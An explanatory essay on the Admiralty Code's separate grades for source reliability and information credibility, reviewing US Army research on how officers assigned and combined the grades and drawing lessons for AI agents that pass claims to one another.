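# Grading the source separately from the claim when AI agents exchange information

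## What it means to grade a source and a claim separately

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching the web, running programs, reading files and exchanging messages with other models. Much of the information it uses comes from documents or other agents, and it has not checked this information itself, so it must decide how far to rely on each claim before continuing. Intelligence services have always had the same problem with human informants, and since the Second World War many of them have given each report two grades. The first, source reliability, is how far a reader can trust the source, judged mainly by its past record. The second, information credibility, is how likely the particular claim is to be true, given other information on the subject.

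A source and its claim deserve different grades often enough to matter. Tastes Of History (2020), a history website that draws on UK military doctrine, describes a thoroughly trusted source who relies on a piece of information that others have discredited. The claim deserves a low grade, but the source's record is still good. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, an undated guide for practitioners, gives the opposite case. A company's analyst has a contact at a competitor who exaggerates and has passed on rumours as first-hand observation, but who once correctly reported a product launch six months in advance. An analyst who graded only the contact would have discarded that report, and one who judged the contact by that report alone would believe the next rumour.

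Mistakes of this kind can have serious consequences. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) describe an informant, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have been a chemical engineer in Iraq's biological weapons programme. The informant's claims were fabricated, yet significant evidence used to support the US-led invasion of 2003 was based on them.

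### The Admiralty Code

The best-known system for grading sources and claims separately is the Admiralty Code, or NATO System. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* traces it to 1939, when British Naval Intelligence was receiving large numbers of reports from ships, agents and allied services. The director, John Godfrey, wanted to mark how good each report was without writing a long caveat on it, and he usually gets the credit for the scheme. NATO later adopted and standardised it, and the United States Army prints a matrix for grading sources and information as an appendix to its manual *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006).

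A rater, the person who assigns the grades, gives each report one letter and one number. Both grades stay with the report when it goes to a reader, who often had no part in the grading and must decide how much to rely on the report. The scales below share rows only to save space, and the system does not tie A to 1 or B to 2.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
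| A | Completely reliable: no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by other independent sources; logical; consistent with other information |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts; valid information most of the time | 2 | Probably true: not confirmed; logical; consistent with other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: doubts, but some valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: not confirmed; reasonably logical; agrees with some other information |
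| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubts, but some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtful: not confirmed; possible but not logical; no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competency; history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: not confirmed; not logical; contradicted by other information |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

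F and 6 mean that the rater doesn't know enough to judge, although their position suggests that they are the worst grades. A source graded E has a bad record, while a source graded F has no record that the rater could use and may turn out to be excellent. Similarly, a 6 is not a judgement against the claim. An earlier NATO standard, from 2003, used 6 for information so new that the rater had no known pattern of behaviour to compare it with. A program that converted the letters to the numbers one to six and took an average would therefore rate a newcomer below a known fabricator.

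A source's letter grade is supposed to change slowly. According to *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, a source earns an A over many reports and loses it through a pattern of decline rather than a single miss. The guide's example of a C is a supplier of public records whose data an investigator has found mostly accurate, with errors in roughly a quarter of cases. For a technical source such as a sensor, the grade depends on the known accuracy and limits of the equipment. Tastes Of History advises a lower reliability grade for a human source who reports on a technical matter and whose expertise is unknown, so a grade earned on one subject does not carry over safely to another.

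Each report gets a new number. A claim gets a 1 only if a separate channel confirms it. The same guide gives the example of a report that a competitor plans to leave a market. The report becomes a 1 when a trade publication cites company insiders, the firm's job postings show a hiring freeze in that line of business, and a supplier reports cancelled orders. Without that confirmation, the report would be a 2, even if it were just as logical and consistent with the file.

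Doctrine requires raters to grade the source and the claim independently. Tastes Of History explains that even the most reliable source can produce wrong information, and that a source does not become reliable by supplying something that is later confirmed. If a source's good letter grade improves the number grade of a claim that nobody has verified, one well-regarded source can distort a whole assessment.

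A5 means that a completely reliable source has reported something improbable. The reader then has reason to ask whether someone has misled the source, or whether the rest of the file is wrong, since several sources can share the same error. E1 means that an unreliable source has reported something that independent sources confirm. The reader can use the claim because the other sources support it, but the original source keeps its E. B2 is the ordinary good report, in which a usually reliable source makes a claim that fits the other information but is not yet confirmed. F6 means that the rater has no basis for judging either the source or the claim. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* calls F6 the most common pair in open-source work, which is research from public material such as websites.

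### How agents pass claims to one another

An AI agent may receive a claim in a message from another agent giving a result or an opinion, in a document it retrieves from the web or a database, or in another agent's summary of material the receiver never sees. Developers often arrange agents in a pipeline, where one agent's output is the next one's input. In other arrangements, several agents answer the same question and can see each other's answers. A peer is an agent whose answer the deciding agent can see.

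AI agents usually exchange information without grading it. Suppose a search agent reads ten pages about a company and hands a paragraph to a second agent, which is writing a briefing. One sentence in the paragraph rests on a regulator's filing and the next on an anonymous forum post, but both sound equally confident. The second agent could ask where each sentence came from or go back to the pages. If it does neither, it can judge the sentences only by the first agent's wording.

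An Admiralty rater would have to mark much of this traffic F6, which would be honest but not very helpful. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* points out that the code suits sources that people can identify and follow over time, but distinguishes poorly among the hundreds of social media accounts an analyst might meet in a day. A long-established account with a verified identity gets the same F as an anonymous one created that morning. Agents are easier to grade than those accounts in one respect, because a developer can quickly build up a record by asking the same agent many questions with known answers. That record holds only as long as the agent stays the same, and a new underlying model, new instructions or a new subject may call for a return to F.

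### What "independent" can mean

The rule that the two grades be independent is easy to agree with, partly because the word covers at least three different things.

It can mean that the rater judges them separately. The doctrine asks raters to choose the claim's number by looking at the claim and other information on the subject, without considering the source's reputation. A human rater who has read the source's name cannot easily ignore it. With language models, a developer can enforce the rule by giving one model the claim with the name removed and another model the source's record without the claim. But as Tastes Of History observes, a source's expertise, motivation and access affect both reliability and credibility, so two raters who never confer may still rely on some of the same facts.

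Grading a source and a claim separately can also mean only that the record keeps two entries. If someone reduces A5 and E1 to a single mark each, both may come out as "medium", although A5 calls for an inquiry and E1 for use of the claim. Separate entries also make later corrections easier. When a source turns out to be a fabricator, an analyst can find every report that carries the source's letter and change that letter without touching the evidence behind the numbers, except where a number relied on that source for confirmation. But a rater can still form one overall impression and write it down twice, which makes the record look more informative than it is.

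In the strongest sense, separate grades would be statistically independent, so knowing the source's letter would not help predict the claim's number. The doctrine does not need this, and it is not generally true. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims from one source are true, but only 30 of every 100 from another. A rater who never learns which source sent which claim, and who tells true claims from false ones correctly four times in five, will mark 74 of every 100 claims from the first source as true and 38 of every 100 from the second. Even though the rater grades without knowing the source, the first source gets far more good numbers because more of its claims are true.

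A source's track record is evidence about whether its next report is accurate. If a source has been right nine times in ten on similar matters, that is a reason to expect the next report to be right, and it may be the only reason available before anyone has examined the report. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* overstates the rule when it holds that a track record tells an analyst nothing about whether today's report is accurate. The record should affect the source's letter grade but not the claim's number grade, because a formula that combines the two would otherwise count the record twice.

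A correlation between the letter and number grades in a file therefore does not by itself prove that the raters mixed the two, since honest grading would also produce some correlation. There is some other evidence that raters do mix them. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) starts from experimental findings that officers perceive the two dimensions as strongly correlated, though they are instructed to estimate them independently.

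Sources must also be statistically independent of each other for their agreement to earn a claim a 1. Two agents that have read the same web page do not confirm each other, whatever their reliability grades.

### What would count as weighing claims better

The simplest way to test whether grading the source and the claim separately helps an agent weigh what it hears is to measure the share of final answers that are correct. Users care about this result, but it is an imprecise measure of how well the agent weighs information. An agent that already knew the answer gains nothing from grades, and an agent can accept a false claim and still answer correctly because the claim did not matter.

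A finer measure uses the agent's degree of belief. An agent is well calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives an 80% chance of being true, about 80% are true. A common score for such beliefs is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. Suppose two agents lean towards a claim that turns out false, one at 0.55 and the other at 0.99. The first has a squared error of about 0.30 and the second about 0.98, a difference that a count of right and wrong answers would miss. But a well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell true claims from false ones. If 60% of all incoming claims are true, an agent that answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.24, and an agent that sorts the claims well can score much lower.

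The third measure needs to count both the true claims and the false claims that the agent accepts. Suppose that without grades, an agent accepts 54 of 60 true claims and 16 of 40 false ones. If grades reduce the false acceptances to 6 and the agent still accepts 54 true claims, it has become better at weighing claims. If it accepts 6 false claims but only 30 true ones, it has mostly become more suspicious. Both results would get the same score on a test that counted only the false claims accepted, and an agent that accepted nothing would score even better.

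All of these measures require someone to know which claims are true. Researchers who study intelligence analysis often don't, so they measure coherence instead, meaning whether a person's judgments agree with one another and with the rules of probability. Karvetski and Mandel first asked each participant what probability of accuracy a grade such as A1, C3 or F3 implied, and later compared the participant's conclusions about a case with those that followed from the participant's own figures. In an earlier study by Mandel, which they cite, intelligence analysts gave probabilities for two rival hypotheses and then chose between them. Only 53% of the analysts chose the hypothesis they had called more probable in all eight problems, and brief training in probabilistic reasoning raised this to 83%. Coherence tends to go together with accuracy in forecasting, but it is weaker evidence than checking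 judgments against the truth. An agent could believe that E sources are right 95% of the time, reason consistently from that figure, and be wrong about nearly everything those sources report.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure. To test whether separating the grades helps, an experimenter has to compare an agent that receives two grades with one that receives the same evidence combined into a single score. Comparing two grades with none can only show that some information about quality is better than no information, which few people would doubt. If the agent with two grades does better than an agent with none but no better than the agent with a single score, grading has helped but separating the grades has not.

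## How raters assign the two grades, and what critics say of the scales

Two grades give a reader more information than one only if raters use them to record different information. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from the US Army, which began studying the question in the 1960s while building the Tactical Operations System, a computer system for battlefield information. The system rejected any report on the enemy that was missing either grade, and officers in the field often left them out.

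### A week of graded reports

*Certitude judgments in an operational environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined the messages that two divisions of one corps filed during seven days of a field exercise. It focused mainly on spot reports, which are a unit's brief descriptions of something it has just observed. According to *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* (Ringel, Baker and colleagues, 1969), spot reports made up 70% of the messages for intelligence staff, and nearly all of them came from troops in contact with the enemy or from long-range patrols. Officers who had no standard form and wrote on plain paper gave no grades.

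*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* gives the counts for the 695 reports that carried both grades. A diagonal rating is one whose letter and number have the same rank on their scales: A1, B2, and so on down to F6.

| Pair of grades | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| B2 | 518 | 74.5% |
| The other diagonal pairs (A1, C3, D4, E5, F6) | 90 | 12.9% |
| Number further down its scale than the letter, such as A2 or B3 | 75 | 10.8% |
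| Number further up its scale than the letter, such as B1 or D2 | 12 | 1.7% |

In all, 608 of the 695 pairs were diagonal, and 21 of the 36 possible pairs never appeared.

If officers had judged the source and the claim separately, pairs such as A4 (a good source with a doubtful claim) and D2 (a poor source with a sound claim) would have turned up regularly. Judging by the counts, officers seem to have formed one impression of each report, perhaps "fairly good", and recorded it as both a letter and a number. The Army's researchers suspected something similar. Ringel and colleagues describe their hypothesis that many officers privately estimate how likely the information is to be right, then lose much of that estimate when they convert it into one of the six categories.

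### Whether honest grading could produce the pattern

But good sources do tend to send good reports, more so in exercises than in war. According to Ringel and colleagues, the scenarios for such exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive data, or information with no history behind it. The sources were mostly the army's own soldiers. A patrol that reports three tanks at a crossroads is usually reliable, and its report is plausible but not yet confirmed, so B2 is the right grade. An officer could correctly give that grade hundreds of times in a week.

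Officers who were this fond of B and of 2 would have produced many diagonal pairs even if they had chosen the letter and the number with no link between them. The counts put a limit on how many. Chance would have produced the most if B and 2 had each appeared on 80.8% of the reports, the highest equal shares that 87 off-diagonal pairs allow. The two would then have coincided on about 65% of the reports, and at most another 4% would have landed elsewhere on the diagonal. That makes about 480 diagonal pairs, against the 608 that the officers produced. So the popularity of B and 2 accounts for most of the pattern, but the grades were also linked. (A developer can run the same check on grades from a language model, since it needs nothing except the counts.)

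Honest grading would also produce some link between the two grades. The bottom row of the table is a better test. Its 12 reports include every one that paired a 1 with a letter other than A. A 1 requires confirmation, which depends much more on who else was watching than on the first source's record. Sources graded B sent at least 518 reports, so officers can have marked at most about 2% of them as confirmed.

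Officers marked reports from sources graded A as confirmed far more often. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) puts A1 and B2 together at 80% of all ratings, which leaves roughly 38 reports for A1. Even if all 75 reports in the third row also came from A sources, officers marked about a third of A sources' reports as confirmed. It is hard to see why other units would confirm a third of the reports from the best sources but only one in fifty from sources that were slightly worse. Perhaps the A sources included headquarters that passed on reports only after checking them. A simpler explanation is that officers used A1 as a single mark for "certain" and B2 as a single mark for "good".

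The bottom row would also contain F2, the proper grade for a sensible report from a unit whose record the rater doesn't know. A week of reports from many small patrols should have included some such reports, unless the officers felt they knew all their own units well enough to judge them.

These inferences are limited because all the reports came from two divisions, so a few staff officers with a fixed habit could have supplied much of the total. The counts also don't show which reports were true. An experimenter could settle the matter by giving raters the same claim under the names of different sources and checking whether the number they assigned changed. The one-judgment explanation does fit Samet's later experiment, in which most officers treated the two grades as closely related.

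### How one grade influences the other

In *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, a critique of the grading methods, Irwin and Mandel (2019) write that the two grades become linked in part because raters use a source's reliability as a cue to the credibility of what it reports. They cite *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) for this point.

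A source's record is evidence about its next report, but it should affect only the letter grade. When an officer also uses it to set the number, a reader who sees B2 will wrongly assume that the 2 is based on separate evidence.

The claim can also influence the source's grade. An officer who has never dealt with a unit may read a clear and plausible message from it and conclude that the unit is reliable, much as a language model may judge another agent by the answer in front of it. The letter grade then reflects none of the unit's history. Either habit puts reports on the diagonal, so counting diagonal ratings can't distinguish the two.

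When officers departed from the diagonal, they ranked the claim lower than the source 75 times and higher only 12 times. This is some evidence for the habit that Miron and colleagues studied, since it would happen if officers started from the source's rank and marked the claim down when something about it looked wrong, but seldom marked it up. But the rules explain part of the split, because a plausible but unconfirmed claim from a completely reliable source should get A2. The counts do not show how many of the 75 were of this kind.

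### Officers against their instructors

Baker and Mace followed the field study with a test of officers enrolled in an intelligence course. They compared the officers' grades with the "school solution", the grades the instructors considered correct. Samet reports that the officers differed from the instructors about 15% of the time on reliability and about 49% on accuracy, the older US name for information credibility. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* credits these figures to the 1968 study, but Samet, writing for the Army's research institute, says they come from the follow-up test.

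The difference between 15% and 49% has at least two possible causes. Officers may have judged the source correctly and then copied its rank into the number, which would make the letters right and many of the numbers wrong. Or they may have tried to judge the claim separately but found the number scale confusing, which would produce the same result. The second cause is plausible because Ringel and colleagues describe the accuracy scale as complex, with several dimensions, and the reliability scale as having one.

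In either case, comparing officers' grades with the school solution measured their agreement with the doctrine as the instructors taught it. An officer who gave a true report a 2 would have been marked wrong if the instructors had given it a 4.

The Army's researchers also tested whether a decision flow diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ended in a grade, would help officers. One version followed the Army's field manual, and the other included suggestions from teachers at the intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Officers who used a diagram were no faster and no more accurate than those without one. Ringel and colleagues concluded that an intelligence officer in the field has no time for such a scheme, even with every step drawn out.

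Time may not have been the only problem. A diagram that puts the questions in a sensible order still doesn't give an officer the information needed to answer them. If an officer doesn't know whether two patrols each saw the same column of vehicles or one heard about it from the other over the radio, neither the diagram nor the manual will help the officer decide whether the report has been independently confirmed.

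In a further study, the researchers gave students at the intelligence school a set of spot reports and told them to pick the four most important, then the next four, and then the four after that. The students' choices agreed to a statistically significant degree. Importance differs from credibility, since a report of an imminent attack matters even when it is doubtful. But the result does show that officers could evaluate reports fairly consistently when they did not have to use these two scales.

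### Words without fixed meanings

Irwin and Mandel argue that existing methods of grading information hide the rater's subjective judgment instead of guiding it. A grade such as B2 looks like a measurement, but it may record little more than an officer's impression. They sort the faults into three kinds: communicative (what the wording of the scales conveys), criterial (what raters must consider when choosing a grade), and structural (how the scheme is put together).

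The communicative faults are the easiest to show. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* reviews a study by Johnson in which officers gave "improbable" an average probability of 0.17, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 0.70. Answers for "probable" ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, so one officer's "improbable" could mean a higher probability than another's "probable". Another researcher, Wark, found much better agreement on "probably", which 90% of respondents placed at 0.75, but only 53% placed "possibly" at 0.50.

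Such words also carry a positive or negative slant, separate from the probability they express. "Possibly true" and "doubtfully true" could both describe a claim with a 40% chance of being right, but the first encourages a reader to use the claim and the second discourages it. The same review describes experiments in which people grouped expressions by their slant, and concludes that raters tend to work with about three levels on each scale instead of six.

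The letters have similar problems. A source earns a B if it has given valid information "most of the time", which could mean 55% of the time or 95%. The definitions of C and D both mention valid information in the past, and differ mainly in that the rater's doubt is "significant" for a D. Two raters who agree on every fact in the same file could reasonably choose different letters.

### Criteria that fail in ordinary cases

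Raters give each source a single letter, even though a source may be more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose an informant has sent 80 reports on shipping, of which 76 were right, and 20 on politics, of which 8 were right. Overall, 84 of the 100 reports were right, which most raters would grade B, "usually reliable." That grade is too low for the next report on shipping and far too high for the next one on politics. A single letter would be just as misleading for an AI agent that writes correct code but gives poor legal advice. A rater could keep a separate letter for each subject, but the standard format has room for only one.

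The letter also combines authenticity, trustworthiness and competency, which need not go together. An honest villager who can't tell one type of missile from another and a missile engineer who lies for money may both get a D. The reader should treat them differently, asking the villager only about what an untrained person can see and looking for the engineer's motive. A defector with ten accurate reports but an unproven identity is even harder to grade, because the record suggests a B and the doubt about authenticity suggests a D. The definitions don't specify which should prevail.

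Accounts differ somewhat on what the letter measures. Samet, following the Army field manual of 1971, describes reliability as an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* treats it as the officer's degree of trust in the source's honesty. An honest source with poor eyesight would get a low grade under Samet's definition but a high one under the other.

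The US manual's definitions for the number scale combine three facts about a claim: whether other sources confirm it, how logical it is, and how it compares with other information. Confirmation has two possible answers, logic three and comparison four, which makes 24 combinations. The definitions of grades 1 to 5 describe only five of these, and only a few of the others are impossible. For example, none of the five definitions fits a claim that one independent source confirms and two others contradict. The claim is too disputed for a 1, and the definition of 5 applies only to claims that nobody has confirmed. A rater has to ignore part of a definition to grade it, and another rater may ignore a different part. This alone could produce much of the disagreement that Baker and Mace found.

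Grade 1 depends on confirmation, but the rater does not have to show that the confirming sources are independent. Samet reprints the definition of the top grade as "confirmed by other sources", and the later US definition adds "independent". Even with that word, the grade comes without a list of the sources or an explanation of how the rater ruled out a common origin. A reader who sees a 1 on a report of tanks can't tell whether three patrols each saw them or three headquarters each repeated one patrol's message, which would be only one observation.

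Samet also questions whether a 1 always deserves more belief than a 2, since a few sources might confirm one another on a highly improbable claim. The US manual's definition of 1 excludes this case by also requiring the claim to be logical and consistent with other information, but a rater who goes by the label "confirmed" may stop after counting sources.

New information gets poor grades on this scale. Suppose a patrol is the first to report bridging equipment near a river that the staff do not expect the enemy to cross. Nobody can confirm the report, and nothing in the file resembles it. As *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* words the scale, a claim that is possible but has no other information on its subject gets a 4, "doubtfully true". But a lack of other information is no reason to think the report false, and warnings of a surprise attack will often begin with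 a report like this. If the file contains an earlier, mistaken assessment that the enemy has no bridging equipment, the patrol's report drops to a 5. A false report that agreed with the mistake would get a 2 and, once in the file, would make the next true report look even less likely.

The same report could also get a 6, which applies when the rater has no basis for judging whether the information is valid. Raters often have no such basis when there is no other information on the subject, so grades 4 and 6 overlap. The choice matters because a reader will take "doubtfully true" as evidence against the claim and "cannot be judged" as no evidence either way. The US manual reserves 4 for claims that are also "not logical", in an attempt to separate the two grades, but this leaves a gap for logical first reports. Such a report cannot be a 2 or a 3, because there is no other information for it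 to agree with. It cannot be a 4 because it is logical, or a 5 because nothing contradicts it, and its logic is arguably a basis for judgment, which rules out a 6.

### A scheme that invites the overlap

The structural faults concern how the two scales relate. The rule of independent grading is hard to follow because the number that grades the claim has two conflicting meanings. Its labels, such as "probably true", describe the overall chance that the claim is true. Samet likewise explains accuracy as the probability that a reported fact is true given all other available information. A rater who uses this meaning should consider the source's record. The detailed definitions, however, cover only confirmation, logic and agreement with the file, so a rater who follows them should leave the record out.

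An officer who gives B2 to a claim because a good patrol sent it may therefore be applying the label "probably true" correctly. Telling officers to grade the source and the claim more independently will not help much while that label remains. A developer who wants two separate grades from a language model would do better to drop the label and have the model grade how well the claim fits the evidence from other sources.

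The required fields in the Army's computer system probably made matters worse. An officer with no opinion about a source still had to enter a letter, and B2 was a safe entry that nobody was likely to question. The scales provide F and 6 for this situation, but an officer who entered F6 on report after report might have seemed not to be doing the job.

### What the critics would use instead

Irwin and Mandel propose replacing rigid, all-purpose methods with flexible guidelines that suit the context. They recommend that raters give a numerical probability that information is accurate, that the people who collect information work more closely with the analysts who use it, and that raters revisit their evaluations as new information arrives. For example, raters could raise the river patrol's report from "unknown" to "likely" after a second unit saw the equipment.

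The idea of using a numerical probability dates back to at least 1969, when Ringel and colleagues suggested that officers' direct estimates might replace the two ratings. Samet also proposed a single value that reflected all the available information, including the source's past record. The main advantage of a numerical probability is that people can check whether it is well calibrated, and an overconfident rater can learn to correct for the error. Nobody can check the calibration of "possibly true", because the phrase is compatible with almost any result.

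Using numbers does not give the rater more information, though. An officer who cannot tell whether two patrols are independent has the same problem whether he writes 0.7 or 2. A single probability also hides whether the doubt concerns the source or the claim. A rater could avoid this by stating one probability for the claim and keeping the source's record on each subject beside it, with a short note on what confirms the claim and where the confirmation came from. This would take longer than writing B2, which the Army's officers already lacked time to do, but a language model can write the note in seconds.

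### The case for keeping two scales

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* lists several strengths of the existing scales before turning to their faults. Both grades matter to a reader, and each scale has enough levels for fairly fine distinctions. A two-character rating also fits on any form, and officers from different countries can read it without translating a paragraph of caveats.

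Defenders can add that the format makes a rater answer two questions when a busy officer might have asked only one. Many officers seem to have given a single answer anyway, judging by the 518 B2s. Still, in 87 reports, one in every eight, officers gave the letter and the number different ranks, and in most of those they marked down the claim but not its source. The exercise involved almost no deception. In a war or on the open web, sources that are usually right pass on false claims more often, so a reader benefits more from a rater who notices them.

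## How readers turn two grades into one judgment

A reader who receives a report marked B2 has to decide how far to believe it, and the Admiralty Code gives no rule for turning the two grades into one degree of belief. Samet studied how 37 US Army captains combined the grades. The captains had nearly finished a career course in military intelligence, and 21 had used the scales before the course, for a median of about a year.

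The captains filled in paper forms and repeated most of them two weeks later. Forty-nine officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded 12 whose answers were incoherent, so the results come from the more careful readers. Even they earned only 64% of the points on a short quiz about the wording of the scales. Samet then gave them the field manual's section on grading, which they could consult during the main tasks.

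### How much each grade counts

One form contained 100 pairs of imaginary reports. The captains knew that the enemy would attack one of two camps. In each pair, one report named camp X and the other camp Y, and the reports otherwise differed only in their grades. One always had the better letter and the other the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains sided with the better number in 72% of the pairs in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain sided with the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

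On another form, the captains imagined a report that the enemy would attack their own camp the next day. They gave the probability of an attack for each of 25 pairs of grades. Samet left out F and 6 because those grades express no judgment. The captains' average answers were:

| Information credibility | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
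| 3 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

On average, one step down the number scale lowered the estimate by 0.15, and one step down the letter scale lowered it by 0.07. The captains found a confirmed claim from an unreliable source (E1) about as believable as a possible claim from a completely reliable one (A3).

The captains also gave probabilities for reports that carried only one grade. The averages were 0.86 for an A alone, 0.18 for an E, 0.93 for a 1 and 0.21 for a 5. These figures suggest that the captains gave the number more weight than the letter when the two conflicted. A weighted average with three-quarters of the weight on the number and one quarter on the letter is 0.74 for E1 and 0.37 for A5, close to the captains' own averages of 0.75 and 0.38.

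When the two grades agreed, the captains seem to have treated the second as further evidence for what the first suggested. They gave A1 a probability of 0.96, higher than their figure for either grade alone, and E5 a probability of 0.14, lower than either, so averaging doesn't explain these answers.

Psychologists have found similar averaging outside intelligence work. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976) ran one experiment with sources who differed in mechanical expertise and another in which people rated how likeable someone was from adjectives supplied by acquaintances. A more credible source had more influence on the judgment, but this advantage shrank when the other source was also credible. That is what a relative-weight average predicts. If two sources give the values *x*₁ and *x*₂ and have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the reader's judgment is

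(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂).

If an expert has a weight of 3 and a novice a weight of 1, the expert determines 75% of the result. If a second expert replaces the novice, the first expert's share falls to 50%, although nothing about the first expert has changed.

The reader's own interests can also affect the weights. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found that the weight of an estimate depended mainly on the source's expertise. But people who took the buyer's point of view gave more weight to the lower estimate, and those who took the seller's gave more to the higher one. Similarly, an intelligence officer responsible for a camp's safety might give more weight to the more alarming of two reports, whatever their grades.

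Whether the captains were right to favour the number depends on which of its two meanings they had in mind. If the number gives the overall chance that the claim is true, the letter should make no difference, and every entry in the top row of the table should be the same. If the number records only how well the claim fits the other evidence, the letter adds useful information, and the estimates should fall somewhat across the row. The captains' estimates fell from 0.96 to 0.75, but their answers don't show which meaning they used.

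### Guessing one grade from the other

Samet also asked the captains to imagine a computer fault that let only one of a report's two grades through. They estimated the chance that the missing grade had each of its six possible values. Ten captains always answered one in six, whatever grade they saw. Samet interpreted this as following the field manual's instruction to treat the grades as independent. But independence does not make all six values equally common. In the Army's field exercise, about three-quarters of the graded reports were B2, so an officer there who gave each number a one-in-six chance would have greatly underestimated how often 2 appeared.

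The other 27 of the 37 captains expected the grades to match. If they saw a C, they thought a 3 most likely and gave lower chances to numbers further from 3. Samet considered this reasonable, because a source's record is the best guide to a report's accuracy when a reader has no other information. In a questionnaire at the end of the study, 24 of the 37 said they couldn't truly judge the two grades independently when rating a report themselves.

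The captains' answers about F are harder to defend. F means that nobody can judge the source, so it should tell a reader little about the claim. Yet after seeing an F, they put the chance of a 5 at 21% and of a 1 at only 9%. They thought a 6 most likely, at 27%. They apparently read F as the grade below E, an easy mistake because F follows E in the alphabet. Readers who make this mistake would distrust a new source even if the rater had used F as the manual intended.

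### The same grade at different probabilities

The captains disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Individual estimates ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 for both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true". At least one captain gave a report from a "not usually reliable" source a probability of 0.70, while another gave a report from a "completely reliable" source a lower probability. Disagreement generally grew as the grades got worse. Across the 25 pairs of grades, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates averaged 0.45. It was narrowest for A1, where every estimate was between 0.88 and 1.00, and widest for E1.

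The captains agreed much more on the order of the pairs. Samet compared every captain's ranking of the 25 pairs with every other captain's and found an average correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. He also cites a 1967 study by Meeland and Rhyne in which intelligence collectors, analysts and users gave very similar relative weights to the grades.

The codes are therefore more useful for ranking reports than for estimating how likely a claim is to be true. An officer with time to check only one of two reports can use the codes to choose, and most colleagues would choose the same one. But an officer deciding whether to move a camp needs to know whether the chance of an attack is 40% or 80%, and "possibly true" could mean either.

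Some of the disagreement may have come from the imaginary attack rather than the words. Samet did not tell the captains how often the enemy attacked camps. If one captain thought attacks were rare and another thought they were fairly common, both could completely dismiss a report from an E source and still give different probabilities. A better test would tell all readers the same background rate, or ask how much a report changed their estimate.

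Individual captains were fairly consistent over the two weeks. Those who relied most on the number in the first session tended to do so again in the second (correlation 0.74), and the average probabilities hardly changed. Each reader seems to have had a stable scale that other readers did not share. Nobody can correct for this from the code alone. If the rater means 0.65 by B2 and the reader takes it as 0.90, neither has any reason to notice the difference.

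Samet recommended replacing the two grades with a single probability, but he would have kept a separate record of each source's reliability to help manage intelligence collection. Of the captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not. If they could have kept only one of the existing grades, 35 would have chosen the number and 2 the letter. More than 80% blamed any problems with the scales on officers' inability to use them, not on the scales themselves. Samet disagreed with them about the scales, though he also expected it to be very hard to get raters to produce probabilities that matched how often reports turned out to be true.

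### Accuracy and trustworthiness

More recent experiments show that which of the two grades readers favor depends partly on what they are asked. Researchers showed pairs of grades, with no report attached, to 74 working intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British). The analysts used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades was likely to be, and how likely they would be to use it. Everyone rated A1, A5, E1 and E5. Half the design added A3 and C1, and the other half added C5 and E3. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 175 people from Canada and the United States, only 13% of whom had seen the scales before.

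Both grades affected the ratings in both groups. A better letter and a better number each raised the ratings on every question, by similar amounts overall. A good number, such as a 1, raised the ratings less when the source was unreliable than when it was good, even though confirmation from elsewhere is most useful when the original source is weak.

A5 and E1 each combine the best grade on one scale with the worst on the other, so comparing them is the clearest test of how readers weigh the two grades. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy. The trust question was about the information, not the source, so a reader who followed its wording should have answered both questions in much the same way. The analysts apparently thought about the source anyway because of the word "trustworthy".

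The result for trustworthiness is stronger than the result for accuracy. Analysts put more trust in the code with the better letter in all three comparisons (A5 with E1, A3 with C1, and C5 with E3), and non-experts did so in two of the three. The preference for E1 over A5 on accuracy was small, did not appear in the analysts' other two comparisons, and was not statistically significant among the non-experts. With so many comparisons, one small difference could easily be due to chance. Neither group clearly preferred the better letter or the better number when judging informativeness or likelihood of use.

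If language models respond to these words as people do, a developer who asks an agent whether a message is "trustworthy" may get an opinion of the sender. Asking how likely the message is to be accurate would be safer. Accuracy is also closer to what readers act on. In both groups, people who rated a code as more accurate said they would be more likely to use the information, whether the grades were good, bad or mixed. Trustworthiness ratings predicted this only among the non-experts, and only for E5.

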